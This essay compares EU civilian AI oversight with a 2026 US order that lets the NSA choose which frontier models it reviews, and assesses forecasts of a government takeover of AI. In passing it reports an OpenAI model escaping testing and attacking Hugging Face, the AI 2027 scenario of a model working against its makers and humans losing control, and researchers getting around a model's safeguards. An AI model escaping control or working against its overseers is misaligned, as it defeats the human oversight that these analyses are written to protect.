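# Civilian AI regulation now versus national-security control of AI later

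## Civilian regulation, national-security control and the steps between them

The European Union and the United States both want to examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, but in very different ways. The EU's AI Act, a public law, lets a civilian body called the AI Office demand documents from AI companies and evaluate their models. Companies can challenge the office's decisions in the EU's courts. In the United States, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, under which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence and code-making agency, decides which models the government should see before release. The test for choosing them is classified. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's official text in the Federal Register, also includes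 a clause that denies everyone any right enforceable in court.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defense think tank RUSI, treats this contrast as the central issue. It accepts that governments may have good reason to inspect these models, but objects to inspections based on criteria that outsiders cannot see.

On paper, the American arrangement is less coercive than the EU's. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out requiring a license for new models, whereas the EU can fine a company that refuses to cooperate. How much pressure a government applies is a separate matter from how openly it applies it.

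Some advocates of early AI regulation predict that governments will eventually recognize the military and intelligence value of frontier AI, and that security agencies will then take control if accountable civilian oversight is not already in place. The agencies might do so through emergency powers, nationalization or a secret project. Critics reply that early oversight might not prevent this, and might even give the agencies the staff and information they need.

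### Securitization

Scholars of international relations call the move to control by security agencies securitization. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the idea its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) illustrates what they wanted to explain by noting that road accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, yet governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

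Their answer is that somebody has to declare a thing a threat to survival, and others have to accept the declaration. The "securitizing actor" who makes it usually has some authority already, and may be a minister, a bureaucracy or sometimes a lobby. The actor says that something that must survive, most often the state, is in mortal danger, and asks for measures that the normal rules would not allow, such as special powers, secrecy or force. An audience, which may be the whole public or just a circle of politicians and generals, has to accept both the danger and the remedy. Until it does, there is only a "securitizing move". *Securitization Theory*, a handbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, points out that such moves can fail.

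A real danger and an invented one can go through the same steps, so calling AI "securitized" does not show whether frontier models are dangerous. RUSI's analysis grants that they deserve security attention in some respects.

A government can also take a danger seriously without leaving ordinary politics. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) coded twenty-five American texts on AI from government agencies, scientific organizations and the press. They found two kinds of language in the government texts. In the first, officials name an adversary, stress urgency and help justify secrecy and unconstrained action. In the second, they describe diffuse risks and call for monitoring, safety margins and regulators. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used this language of risk. The sample is small and the researchers chose it themselves,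 but the distinction is useful because civilian regulation is roughly what officials call for when they use the language of risk. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also prefer that language, arguing that risk management lasts longer and leaves more room for countries to cooperate.

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht uses "securitisation" more loosely in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, an essay from the spring of 2025. Leicht pictures a spectrum with the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the atomic bomb, at one end, energy production somewhere in the middle, and computers and the internet near the other end. AI moves toward the Manhattan Project end whenever decisions about developing or releasing it pass from civilian and commercial circles to national-security ones, even if nobody has given a speech or won over an audience.

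The looser sense covers more cases in AI policy. An agency director who sets a classified threshold has moved a decision into the security domain without declaring anything to the public. Later scholars noticed that the 1998 theory misses such cases. Baele and Thomson describe research on quiet practices, such as linking security databases to other databases or founding specialist offices, that turn an issue into a security matter without any announcement. But the older definition, unlike Leicht's, allows for refusal. If an audience can reject a securitizing move, then a security takeover of AI is a political event that some people are in a position to refuse.

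### The ladder of state control

Many steps lie between a rule that makes companies publish reports and a secret government laboratory. The table lists them from lightest to heaviest, roughly as they would work in the United States.

| Step | Who decides | What the public sees | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rules | Legislators, then a civilian regulator | The rule and most of what companies file | Companies, in court |
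| Testing agreements | The agency and the company, by contract | Often just that an agreement exists | No one, but either side can leave |
| Licensing | A regulator acting under a statute | The criteria and usually the decisions | Applicants, in court |
| Security mandates, such as export controls or vetting of staff | The executive, on security officials' advice | The general rule, seldom the evidence behind an order | Companies, on narrow grounds |
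| Compelled priority for government orders | The president, or a department acting for the president | The statute and regulations, not always the orders | Companies, first to the agency itself |
| Equity stakes | The executive and the company's board | The terms, if the company's shares trade publicly | Shareholders, in court |
| Nationalization | Legislators, or the executive under an emergency law | The takeover and the price | Owners, over its legality and their compensation |
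| Secret state project | The president and a few security officials | Possibly nothing | No one outside, though a few cleared legislators can ask questions |

Even under arrangements close to civilian regulation, the public may learn little about how AI models are tested. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not let the public see the testing and left out some frontier companies.

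Some of that secrecy is hard to avoid. The company Scale AI and the government's AI testing center built DualChem, a 600-question test that measures how much a model helps someone with chemistry that has both good and bad uses. Scale's head of policy explained in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the company kept the questions out of circulation because models learn widely distributed tests. A regulator can withhold the questions and still publish the topics covered and the passing score, but under Trump's order the passing score is secret too.

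That order is hard to assign to a single step. It takes the form of a testing agreement under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, but a security agency decides which models qualify. The Congressional Research Service describes the result as wider voluntary oversight on national-security grounds that stops short of licensing. RUSI warns in its analysis that a government can also require companies to provide what they now offer voluntarily.

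The ladder ranks steps only by how much control they involve. A licensing law with published criteria and a right of appeal involves more control than an informal promise to share models, but it is also easier to hold to account. Courts can review even nationalization. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized it. The steel companies could sue because they knew what had happened to them, but people outside a secret project could not count on knowing how it had affected them.

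A government can also skip some of these steps or combine several. Cheng and Katzke forecast something close to such a combination in *Soft Nationalization*.

Government control often does not come from ownership, although equity stakes and nationalization sit high on the ladder. In 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, but Intel's managers continued to run the company. The government owns the Postal Service, yet security officials have almost no say in how the mail moves. A private shipyard builds the Navy's aircraft carriers to the Navy's specifications. In June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Secretary led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers, and the letter did not depend on the government owning any shares.

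Cheng and Katzke drew the same distinction and added that Washington probably wants only certain kinds of control over AI. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly says that the word "nationalization" "can obscure as much as it clarifies". A government that wants to decide who may use a model, or to see it first, has little reason to buy the company and take on its payroll and debts.

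### The main American agencies and powers

The government's AI testing center is part of NIST. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by late October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center evaluates models that companies agree to share, but it has no power of its own to block a release.

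The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It is part of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, so its involvement brings the military chain of command into AI policy.

The Commerce Department also runs export controls, which limit the goods, software and technical knowledge that may leave the country. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so the rules can apply within a company's own offices. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review. A civilian department therefore holds one of the strongest security powers over AI, with less court supervision than most regulators face.

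The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president make companies fill government orders before those of other customers. It also lets the government pay to expand production that it considers vital to defense. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense to turn a law for war mobilization into a general tool for steering the economy.

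Trump has said that this act and existing national-security laws already give the government enough power to deal with AI threats. Phillips (2026) reports in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that experts are less sure, since nobody has tested such tools against frontier models. Phillips also reported in September that the act was due to expire in December 2026.

In the August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, Leicht invites readers to work out how quickly a president could use the export rules and the Defense Production Act to turn a private AI company into something close to a government body. Leicht thinks these existing powers would achieve much of that change.

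### What makes oversight accountable

An agency's power is limited mainly by statute, published criteria, court review and legislative scrutiny. A statute fixes what an agency may do until legislators vote to change it, whereas a president can revoke an executive order at any time, as Trump did with Biden's 2023 order on AI on the first day of his new term, January 20, 2025. Published criteria let companies know in advance how they will be judged, and let outsiders notice when an agency treats two companies differently. Courts, rather than the agency, make the final decision in a dispute. Legislators can cut an agency's budget or make officials testify, but they conduct much of their oversight of the NSA in closed sessions and cannot tell voters everything they have heard.

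Trump's order of June 2026 does badly on the first three tests. It is not a statute, and its threshold is classified. Most executive orders include a clause denying enforceable rights, so its presence here doesn't indicate unusual secrecy, but it leaves a company that disagrees with the NSA's decision little basis for challenging it in court. The White House finalized the order's voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

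The EU does better on publication, but what it publishes is not always clear. The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but, as RUSI notes in its analysis, does not define the term.

A civilian agency can come close to failing all four tests. The Biden administration created CAISI without an act of Congress, and its work rests on agreements that companies are free not to sign, so there is little for a court to review. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people welcomed the closer tie, hoping it would bring the center more prominence and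 money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why the center had stopped publishing, so CAISI did face at least some legislative scrutiny.

Leicht would still keep civilian agencies involved, because that gives Congress some chance of seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. Once the important information is classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to decide, and few people outside have the clearance to contradict them. This is a reasonable argument about what Congress could still correct, but it offers little help to a company or citizen who wants to know today how CAISI judged a particular model.

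## The argument for regulating early, premise by premise

The argument for building civilian oversight before a crisis has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments will not leave AI alone once they see it as strategically decisive.
2. In a crisis, officials use the institutions, laws and plans they already have.
3. Civilian institutions that can oversee frontier AI take years to build.
4. Control by security agencies is worse than civilian regulation.
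5. So governments should build civilian oversight now.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who thinks a government could build a good regulator in a few weeks has reason to wait, and someone who would welcome a takeover has no reason to prevent one.

Advocates also disagree about what early regulation would achieve. Some claim it would make a national-security takeover of AI less likely, while others claim only that it would make a takeover less harmful if one happened.

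### Who makes the argument

Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, is an early and mild version of this argument. Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months and warned that delay could lead to "knee-jerk regulation" that held back progress without preventing harm. It wanted companies to publish their safety policies and risk tests, with some way for others to check them. It worried about a badly written law and did not discuss security agencies taking control. The eighteen months ended in April 2026, two months before the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

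Other safety advocates had already faced the charge that their proposals would concentrate power. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) argued that government involvement would make the worst dangers of AI worse, and a commenter added that strict rules might lead to totalitarianism. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI, replied there that some kinds of regulation would make totalitarianism less likely. He proposed, at minimum, that developers publicly report what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at most mental work). His maximum proposal was a single United Nations project, with many countries watching and voting on each major training run.

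This is close to a pure preventing claim, but a reporting law for companies does not cover a classified government program unless legislators write it to do so. Kokotajlo was not very confident about regulation, and recalled saying that the most likely outcome was regulatory capture, in which companies get a regulator to serve their interests.

The legal researchers Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make both claims. They assume that AI might transform society within ten years, that nobody knows quite how, that its military uses will inevitably bring some government oversight, and that governments need years to become competent at that oversight. They therefore want governments to collect information, test models, protect whistleblowers and hire experts now, and to hold back heavier rules until the need is clear. They expect a prepared government to be better at running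 a last-minute state project of the kind the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast, and they think a government with other good options would be less likely to start one.

By June 2026 Anthropic wanted more than preparation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had favored transparency laws while it was unclear what form the risks would take, and that the risks had now arrived. He proposed rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The government could block a model that failed third-party testing, but only over the risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated AI research that made those dangers worse. The rules would include safeguards against political favoritism. Amodei's main reason is the danger of the models themselves, but he also warns that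 neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of powerful AI.

In "Locked Down", Leicht expects the security agencies to win. The essay describes a ratchet in which officials respond to each alarming event with a sweeping restriction, retreat partway when people protest, and keep the rest. Leicht's remedies include an incident investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence but does not regulate, and private evaluators good enough that the NSA cannot claim to be the only body with the expertise. Leicht hopes these measures will make each new overreach slightly less attractive, but says they can only "take some of the edge off".

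### Prevention and softening in numbers

A simple model shows how far apart the two claims are. Let q0 be the probability of a security takeover without early regulation and H0 the harm it would do, compared with leaving AI in private hands. Let q1 and H1 be the same quantities with early regulation, and let c be the cost of regulating, including whatever power the regulation itself concentrates. Early regulation is then worthwhile when

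c < q0H0 − q1H1

The numbers in the table are invented. They start from a 60% chance of a takeover that would do 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 60.

| Effect of early regulation | q1 | H1 | Expected harm | Gain before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover less likely | 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Takeover less harmful | 0.6 | 70 | 42 | 18 |
| Both | 0.4 | 70 | 28 | 32 |
| Takeover less likely, but agencies better equipped | 0.5 | 120 | 60 | 0 |

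Prevention and softening together gain 32 and not 38, because a milder takeover only helps in the cases where a takeover still happens. Splitting the right-hand side of the inequality makes this easier to see:

q0H0 − q1H1 = (q0 − q1)H0 + q1(H0 − H1)

The term (q0 − q1)H0 measures the benefit of regulation from preventing takeovers, and q1(H0 − H1) measures the benefit from making the remaining takeovers less harmful. The second term is negative if a civilian regulator's files and staff make a takeover more harmful. In the bottom row, regulation gains 10 through prevention and loses 10 by equipping the national-security agencies, so the country is worse off by the cost of the regulation.

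In this model, early regulation can still help even on Leicht's fatalistic view. If a takeover is certain either way, regulation can't make it less likely, but cutting the harm from 100 to 70 reduces expected harm by 30, compared with 18 when the chance of a takeover is 60%.

The model treats a takeover as a single event, which fits a seizure of companies better than a series of small increases in control that are hard to reverse. It also leaves out the ordinary benefits of regulation, such as fewer accidents, which might justify a regulator even if the argument about takeovers is wrong.

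The cost is probably the hardest quantity to estimate. Winter and Bullock put it very low. They calculate that a reporting rule proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to email the government every few months, and they would fund a measure even if it had a 95% chance of being useless. But their estimate counts money and burdens on companies and leaves out the power that a regulator accumulates.

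### Whether governments will step in

Leicht observes that states have absorbed one powerful technology after another, from tanks to supercomputers. Winter and Bullock also use weapons as an example, pointing out that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons on the open market. They think people who want the government to stay out of AI usually doubt, at least tacitly, that AI will become very powerful.

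One exception is the "Crypto Wars" of the 1990s, when the US government tried and failed to keep strong encryption under its control. Leicht argues that encryption was too hard to contain, whereas AI depends on data centers, expensive chips and the government's goodwill. That seems right for the largest models today. But Leicht also expects their dangerous abilities to reach freely downloadable models that run on ordinary computers unless governments intervene, which would make AI much more like encryption. So the prediction depends on governments acting before the technology spreads.

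Some of the pressure for a takeover has little to do with security. Alex Karp, the head of the defense software company Palantir, said in June 2026 that momentum was with people who want to nationalize the AI companies. Fortune (2026) linked the warning to anger over layoffs that employers blame on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued for giving the government half of the large AI companies. A civilian agency that tests models for cyberattack skills would do nothing about lost jobs or concentrated wealth, so even a very good one might not prevent a takeover driven by those concerns.

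Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the premise more directly. He argues that outright state ownership and "soft" nationalization through equity stakes or profit-sharing both rest on the mistaken belief that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. Once officials accept that belief, he says, they begin choosing which companies and uses deserve support, and then impose reviews and licenses. On this view, advocates of early regulation who insist that AI is strategically decisive have already conceded the main point to those who favor state control.

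Alarm about AI may also make a government takeover more likely. Thierer notes that calls for nationalization arose after ChatGPT's debut, and again after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release. In remarks Thierer quotes, David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, warns that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way and urges fellow conservatives to think harder about the regulations that appeal to them.

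This objection has some force, because people who want to seize the companies use the industry's own words. In *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* (Forever Wars, November 2025), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that if AI is as vital to national security as its makers say, it is too important to leave to them. One of the statements he uses against the industry is Sacks's claim that losing the AI race would shift the world balance of power.

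But even if Anthropic had kept quiet, Mythos would not have stayed hidden for long. Winter and Bullock write that an early version found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and that Anthropic could probably have legally released it without warning. The government would then have learned about its abilities from attacks that used it.

### What officials reach for in a crisis

The withdrawal of Anthropic's two models is the most direct recent evidence that officials use the powers they already have. Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and about a day later the Commerce Department demanded a license before any foreign person could use the models. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Martijn Rasser (2026) argues that the government had no trusted process for checking a security claim about a model and no proportionate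 remedy if the claim was true. He wants Congress to create a review agency with emergency powers designed for AI.

One objection is that companies or politicians would capture such an agency. Rasser replies that the existing system is already open to capture, since one company's unverified report about another company's product can set off a worldwide shutdown. This is a good reply to people who prefer the status quo, but it doesn't show that the new agency would resist capture. That would depend on the safeguards Congress wrote.

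The same episode raises a problem for the claim that regulating early would prevent national-security control later. Rasser notes that lawyers have not settled whether export law applies when a foreigner uses a model that never leaves American servers, so officials may have stretched an existing power to cover the case. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical worker at a frontier lab, thinks the exact text of the Defense Production Act matters less than the government's ability to rewrite law and invoke emergency powers when it is determined enough. If so, officials could also stretch or bypass a civilian AI statute.

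Early civilian regulation might still soften later national-security control. An Anthropic customer sued eleven days after the June letter, arguing that the department had exceeded its statutory authority. A law written for AI would set clearer limits, which such a plaintiff could cite and Congress could enforce.

Existing institutions also shape what officials do between crises. Leicht predicts that once the NSA routinely sees models weeks before release, its officials will notice that they can delay a release by taking longer over the tests. A civilian agency with early access could do the same, and a later president could tell it to.

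### How long institutions take

Winter and Bullock think governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design lawful powers that can adapt. Congress is also slow to pass laws. Winter and Bullock count 27 bills that became law in 2023.

Legislatures can act much faster after a shock. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, and Leicht cites the act to argue that late laws tend to favor the executive. The premise therefore needs a small correction, because a government can build something quickly, but what it builds in a hurry may not be civilian or accountable.

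A rule can also come too early, as the advocates' own examples show. Congress regulated home taping in 1992, shortly before personal computers made the law mostly obsolete. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock conclude from such cases that legislators should build agencies and let them update the definitions. Amodei had a similar worry about early legislation, because Anthropic's own voluntary rules had led its staff to work on requirements that mattered little.

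An agency that can redefine which models it covers is harder for legislators to control than one that applies a fixed threshold, and more useful to whoever takes it over. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that regulators given new powers, or "hammers," might look for problems to use them on. They reply that reporting rules, evaluations and hiring are not weighty powers, and they deliberately leave out any expansion of the Defense Production Act. For the remaining risk, they rely on oversight by elected officials, including the White House.

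That last part offers little protection against a takeover led by the White House itself. Reports and trained staff don't coerce anyone, but they are much of what an agency would need to run an AI company well. Winter and Bullock themselves expect a prepared government to manage a state project better. Whether this preparation would make a takeover milder or easier to carry out depends on who is in charge and what they want, which Winter and Bullock cannot know in advance.

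### Whether control by security agencies is worse

Leicht's case against the security agencies is partly about competence. After an OpenAI model broke out of testing and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, two outside research groups, Redwood Research and METR, took on the job of finding out what had gone wrong. Leicht thinks many people would have felt much worse if an overconfident intelligence agency had done it. Leicht also expects the agencies to sacrifice safety when a quick deployment suits the politicians they answer to.

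Thierer's best evidence on the other side comes from civilian agencies. When the economist Alfred Kahn took over the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares, in the late 1970s, he found it so devoted to protecting the airlines that he helped abolish it. More recently, Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, has threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war and late-night jokes about Trump. The commission meets most of the usual tests of accountability, since it has a statute, published rules and court oversight, but it can still intimidate people.

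Broadcasters knew that Carr was threatening them, and critics could object in public. Neither is assured when the threshold is classified. The greater openness of civilian control is an advantage, though a smaller one than its advocates sometimes suggest. Thierer accepts rules that apply to everyone. If such rules need not lead to state control, perhaps a narrow AI law need not either.

Tabarrok doubts that civilian regulation and military control are alternatives. Governments regulated nuclear power so strictly that the industry stagnated, while they raced each other to build nuclear weapons. AI might likewise end up with tight rules for companies and few for armies. Tabarrok also warns that people who get a law passed may lose control of it. Environmentalists helped pass the National Environmental Policy Act in 1970, and its procedures now delay solar and wind farms while oil and gas projects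 have exemptions. Kokotajlo answered that proponents of regulation know how often it goes wrong and think that leaving AGI unregulated is more dangerous, which is a reason to accept the harm regulation may do but doesn't reduce that harm.

Ackerman rejects the premise because private control seems worse. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and wants the government to seize the companies without compensation. According to the earlier Forever Wars piece, when the AI bubble bursts and the companies ask for rescue, the president could use the Defense Production Act to demand their services at prices barely above confiscation, and then place them under government control. Ackerman concedes that the act may not allow outright nationalization, since Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953,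 but hopes that courts will defer to claims of national security.

In the model, someone with this view assigns negative harm to a takeover, so preventing it counts as a loss. But the plan gives the military operational control of data centers and trusts that socialists will later turn them to democratic ends. Ackerman admits to having no full program for this, the part that worries people who fear security agencies.

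Public ownership could also be civilian. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose turning the companies' research arms into something like national laboratories, with Congress overseeing them, and running their computing like a public utility. They want open, publicly accountable models, so they share the dislike of secret control but reject private ownership. However, their plan begins with a market collapse. Congress might have time to debate its response to that, but it would have much less time after a cyberattack.

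### What would count against the argument

"Regulate now or get something worse later" is hard to refute because its advocates can fit almost any outcome to it. If security agencies take over an unregulated industry, advocates can say the prediction was right. If the agencies take over a regulated one, advocates can say the regulation was too weak or came too late. If nothing happens, they can say that the regulation worked or that the crisis has not come yet. Leicht's ratchet has a similar problem, because even a government that withdraws most of a restriction seems to confirm the trend if it keeps the rest.

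To make the argument testable, advocates would have to say beforehand what counts as adequate regulation, what counts as a takeover and how long they are prepared to wait. If a government suffered a serious AI disaster, had the means to take control and still left development to companies for years, that would be evidence that states do not always step in. It would also count against the argument if a legislature built a competent civilian regulator within months of a crisis and kept it independent.

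The strongest evidence against the preventing claim would be a case where officials had a well-staffed civilian agency with real legal powers and still handed the work to security agencies. The June episode cannot test this, because the American testing center had no power to block a release. Evidence against the softening claim would be a takeover in which the civilian regulator's files, staff or legal powers let security agencies move faster or do more harm than they otherwise could have.

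## Forecasts of a government takeover of AI and how they have fared

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. One of them, *The Project*, predicts when and why the US government will take charge of advanced AI, and what form its control will take. The first of its dates have now arrived, so the essay and later forecasts can be compared with events.

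### Aschenbrenner's Project

Aschenbrenner expected that, as models improved, scientists, executives and officials would become convinced that AGI was close and that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would soon follow. Something would then alarm the US government, perhaps a model that helps novices make biological weapons, a model that hacks critical systems on its own, or the discovery that Chinese spies had got inside the American labs. He expected the mood to change around 2026 or 2027 and a government project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028.

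He does not expect officials to prepare early. His main comparison is with early 2020, when politicians dismissed COVID, but within weeks the country shut down and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The response to the atomic bomb was slower. After Albert Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for research, and the full effort began only in December 1941. If governments behave like this, a year with little government action is weak evidence about the next, so the forecast is hard to disprove before the end of 2028.

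Aschenbrenner thought a looser arrangement than nationalization was more likely, though people often summarize his prediction as nationalization. The labs might work for the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture with the big cloud companies. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

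He also thinks this would be safer than leaving the labs alone. A company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and its chief executive would be unelected. AI labs' own governance arrangements collapsed at their first test, whereas courts, legislators and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American military for a very long time. He argues that only the intelligence agencies could stop China from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Regulation might be enough if AI develops slowly, but not in a year when AI systems were rapidly improving one another and leaders had to make life-and-death decisions on poor evidence.

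But courts and legislators can only restrain what they know about. Aschenbrenner concedes in a footnote that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials, which is a modest check on the power he describes.

### Control in installments

Cheng and Katzke replied in August 2024 that the US government would probably achieve its aims without taking over the companies. They argued that American politicians generally trust private competition. Several of the labs are also tied to companies worth more than a trillion dollars each, and a seizure would wreck share prices and meet enormous legal resistance.

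Cheng and Katzke listed thirteen sets of policy levers that officials could use instead of nationalization. Officials could put government monitors or managers inside a lab, or limit what it may train, whom it may serve and how much computing power it may use. They could also vet staff, restrict research, protect models from theft, buy shares and tax profits. In their account, officials respond to a security problem by choosing a combination that seems strong enough and is legally and politically possible. If the next problem is worse, officials add more levers, and they nationalize only as a last resort.

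One objection is that a government convinced that superintelligence was near would find the money and change the law. Cheng and Katzke answered that officials would probably become convinced over two to five years, and would try lighter measures in the meantime. This is plausible if alarm grows gradually, but less so after a sudden disaster.

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, tells a similar story in month-by-month fiction. The Pentagon quietly signs a contract with the leading American company, "OpenBrain", in late 2026. In February 2027 the president receives a memo with options up to full nationalization, but advisers from the technology industry warn that nationalization would destroy what makes the company valuable. China then steals a model, and military and intelligence staff join the company's security team. In October a whistleblower reveals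 that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against its makers, and the White House puts officials on a joint "Oversight Committee".

The story has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model, and people lose control of its successors. In the other, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. The companies' leaders cooperate because they get places in the new organization.

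Civilian oversight barely matters in either version. Early in 2027, about fifty US officials know what OpenBrain's best model can do, and only five of them work for the civilian AI Safety Institute. The institute's British counterpart doesn't know, because its agreement with OpenBrain covers only models that the company releases. The scenario is fiction, so it isn't evidence about what governments will do, but it points to a real weakness in tying oversight to release. Trump's June 2026 order also counts its 30 days of early access from a model's release to outside partners, so a company could use a powerful model internally for months before that period began.

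### Whether a takeover is inevitable

Aschenbrenner calls the Project inevitable. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note, accepts that governments will want to be heavily involved but argues that this need not produce a single project, since officials could work with several contractors. Rising training costs favor fewer developers, but there is room for a second one if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build. If one company pulled far ahead, the government could make it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best.

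Forethought tentatively thinks a single project would do more harm than good. It would reduce racing among Western companies, but China would probably speed up and try harder to steal the technology. Fewer independent experts would be able to notice if someone had secretly trained the AI to be loyal to that person. Forethought stresses its uncertainty. Its researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who thinks the risk is much higher might reasonably prefer a single project that could stop when it needed to. Forethought also agrees with Aschenbrenner that if centralization is coming, people should start designing a good version early.

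Gideon Futerman objects to Aschenbrenner's claim that the forecast is merely descriptive. He argues that telling officials the country must beat China to superintelligence helps start the race. Aschenbrenner's essays use the phrase "national security" 31 times and the word "humanity" six times. Futerman relies on a 2023 study by the political scientist Nathan Sears of ten dangers to humanity, including nuclear weapons, climate change and the ozone hole. When great powers failed to act together, they had usually treated the danger as a matter of national survival. They cooperated more successfully on the ozone hole and, to some extent, on biological weapons.

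The framing may not have caused the pattern Sears found, though. Atomic bombs offered a military advantage that ozone-depleting chemicals did not, so leaders may have talked about national survival because they already wanted the bomb. If AI offers a similar advantage, better rhetoric may make little difference.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue against a government race to build superintelligence. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, they argue, then rivals have reason to attack before anyone gets it, hurried developers are more likely to lose control of it, and the winning government could use it against its own democracy. Both sides would therefore do better to hold back, provided each could trust the other to do the same. This is a good argument against starting a race, but it is weaker as a prediction that governments won't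 start one, because they have entered ruinous races before.

In March 2025 Leicht argued that the securitization of AI wasn't really happening yet. Trump had recently presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, almost entirely in civilian terms. Customers and investors were already paying for better models, so the government had less reason to step in than it had with the atomic bomb. The technology investors in Trump's coalition also wanted the government to stay out. Leicht suspected that some people predicted securitization because they would gain from it. Large developers would get security rules that kept out newcomers, defense contractors would get business, and safety advocates would get a way to interest Republicans.

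Leicht also complained that researchers had moved from asking whether to securitize AI to asking how. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (July 2025) fits this description, since it starts from a project under direct government control and looks for ways to make that project safer.

By August 2026, in "Locked Down", Leicht thought the agencies would win. The models had become far more useful to them. In 2025 Leicht had judged that ordinary AI progress had marginal military value, but by June 2026 the press was reporting that the NSA used Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, as The Cairo Review notes. The earlier essay allowed that an outside shock could overcome the political barriers. Those barriers may still have had some effect, since Trump reportedly backed out of a stronger order a few weeks before signing the voluntary one.

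### The record to December 2026

| Prediction | What forecasters expected | What has happened | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Aschenbrenner: alarm around 2026 or 2027, a project by 2028 | Alarm and new security controls in 2026, but no project | Right about the alarm, open on the project |
| Trigger | Aschenbrenner: dangerous abilities or Chinese spying | Mythos's hacking skills, and a quarrel over military use | Partly right |
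| Ownership | Cheng and Katzke: growing control without a takeover | No takeover of a lab, but a debate about public stakes | Right |
| Secrecy | Aschenbrenner: vetted researchers at a secure site | A secret testing threshold, while companies go on selling frontier models | Mostly wrong |
| Single project | Aschenbrenner: the leading labs merge | The labs still compete | Wrong so far |

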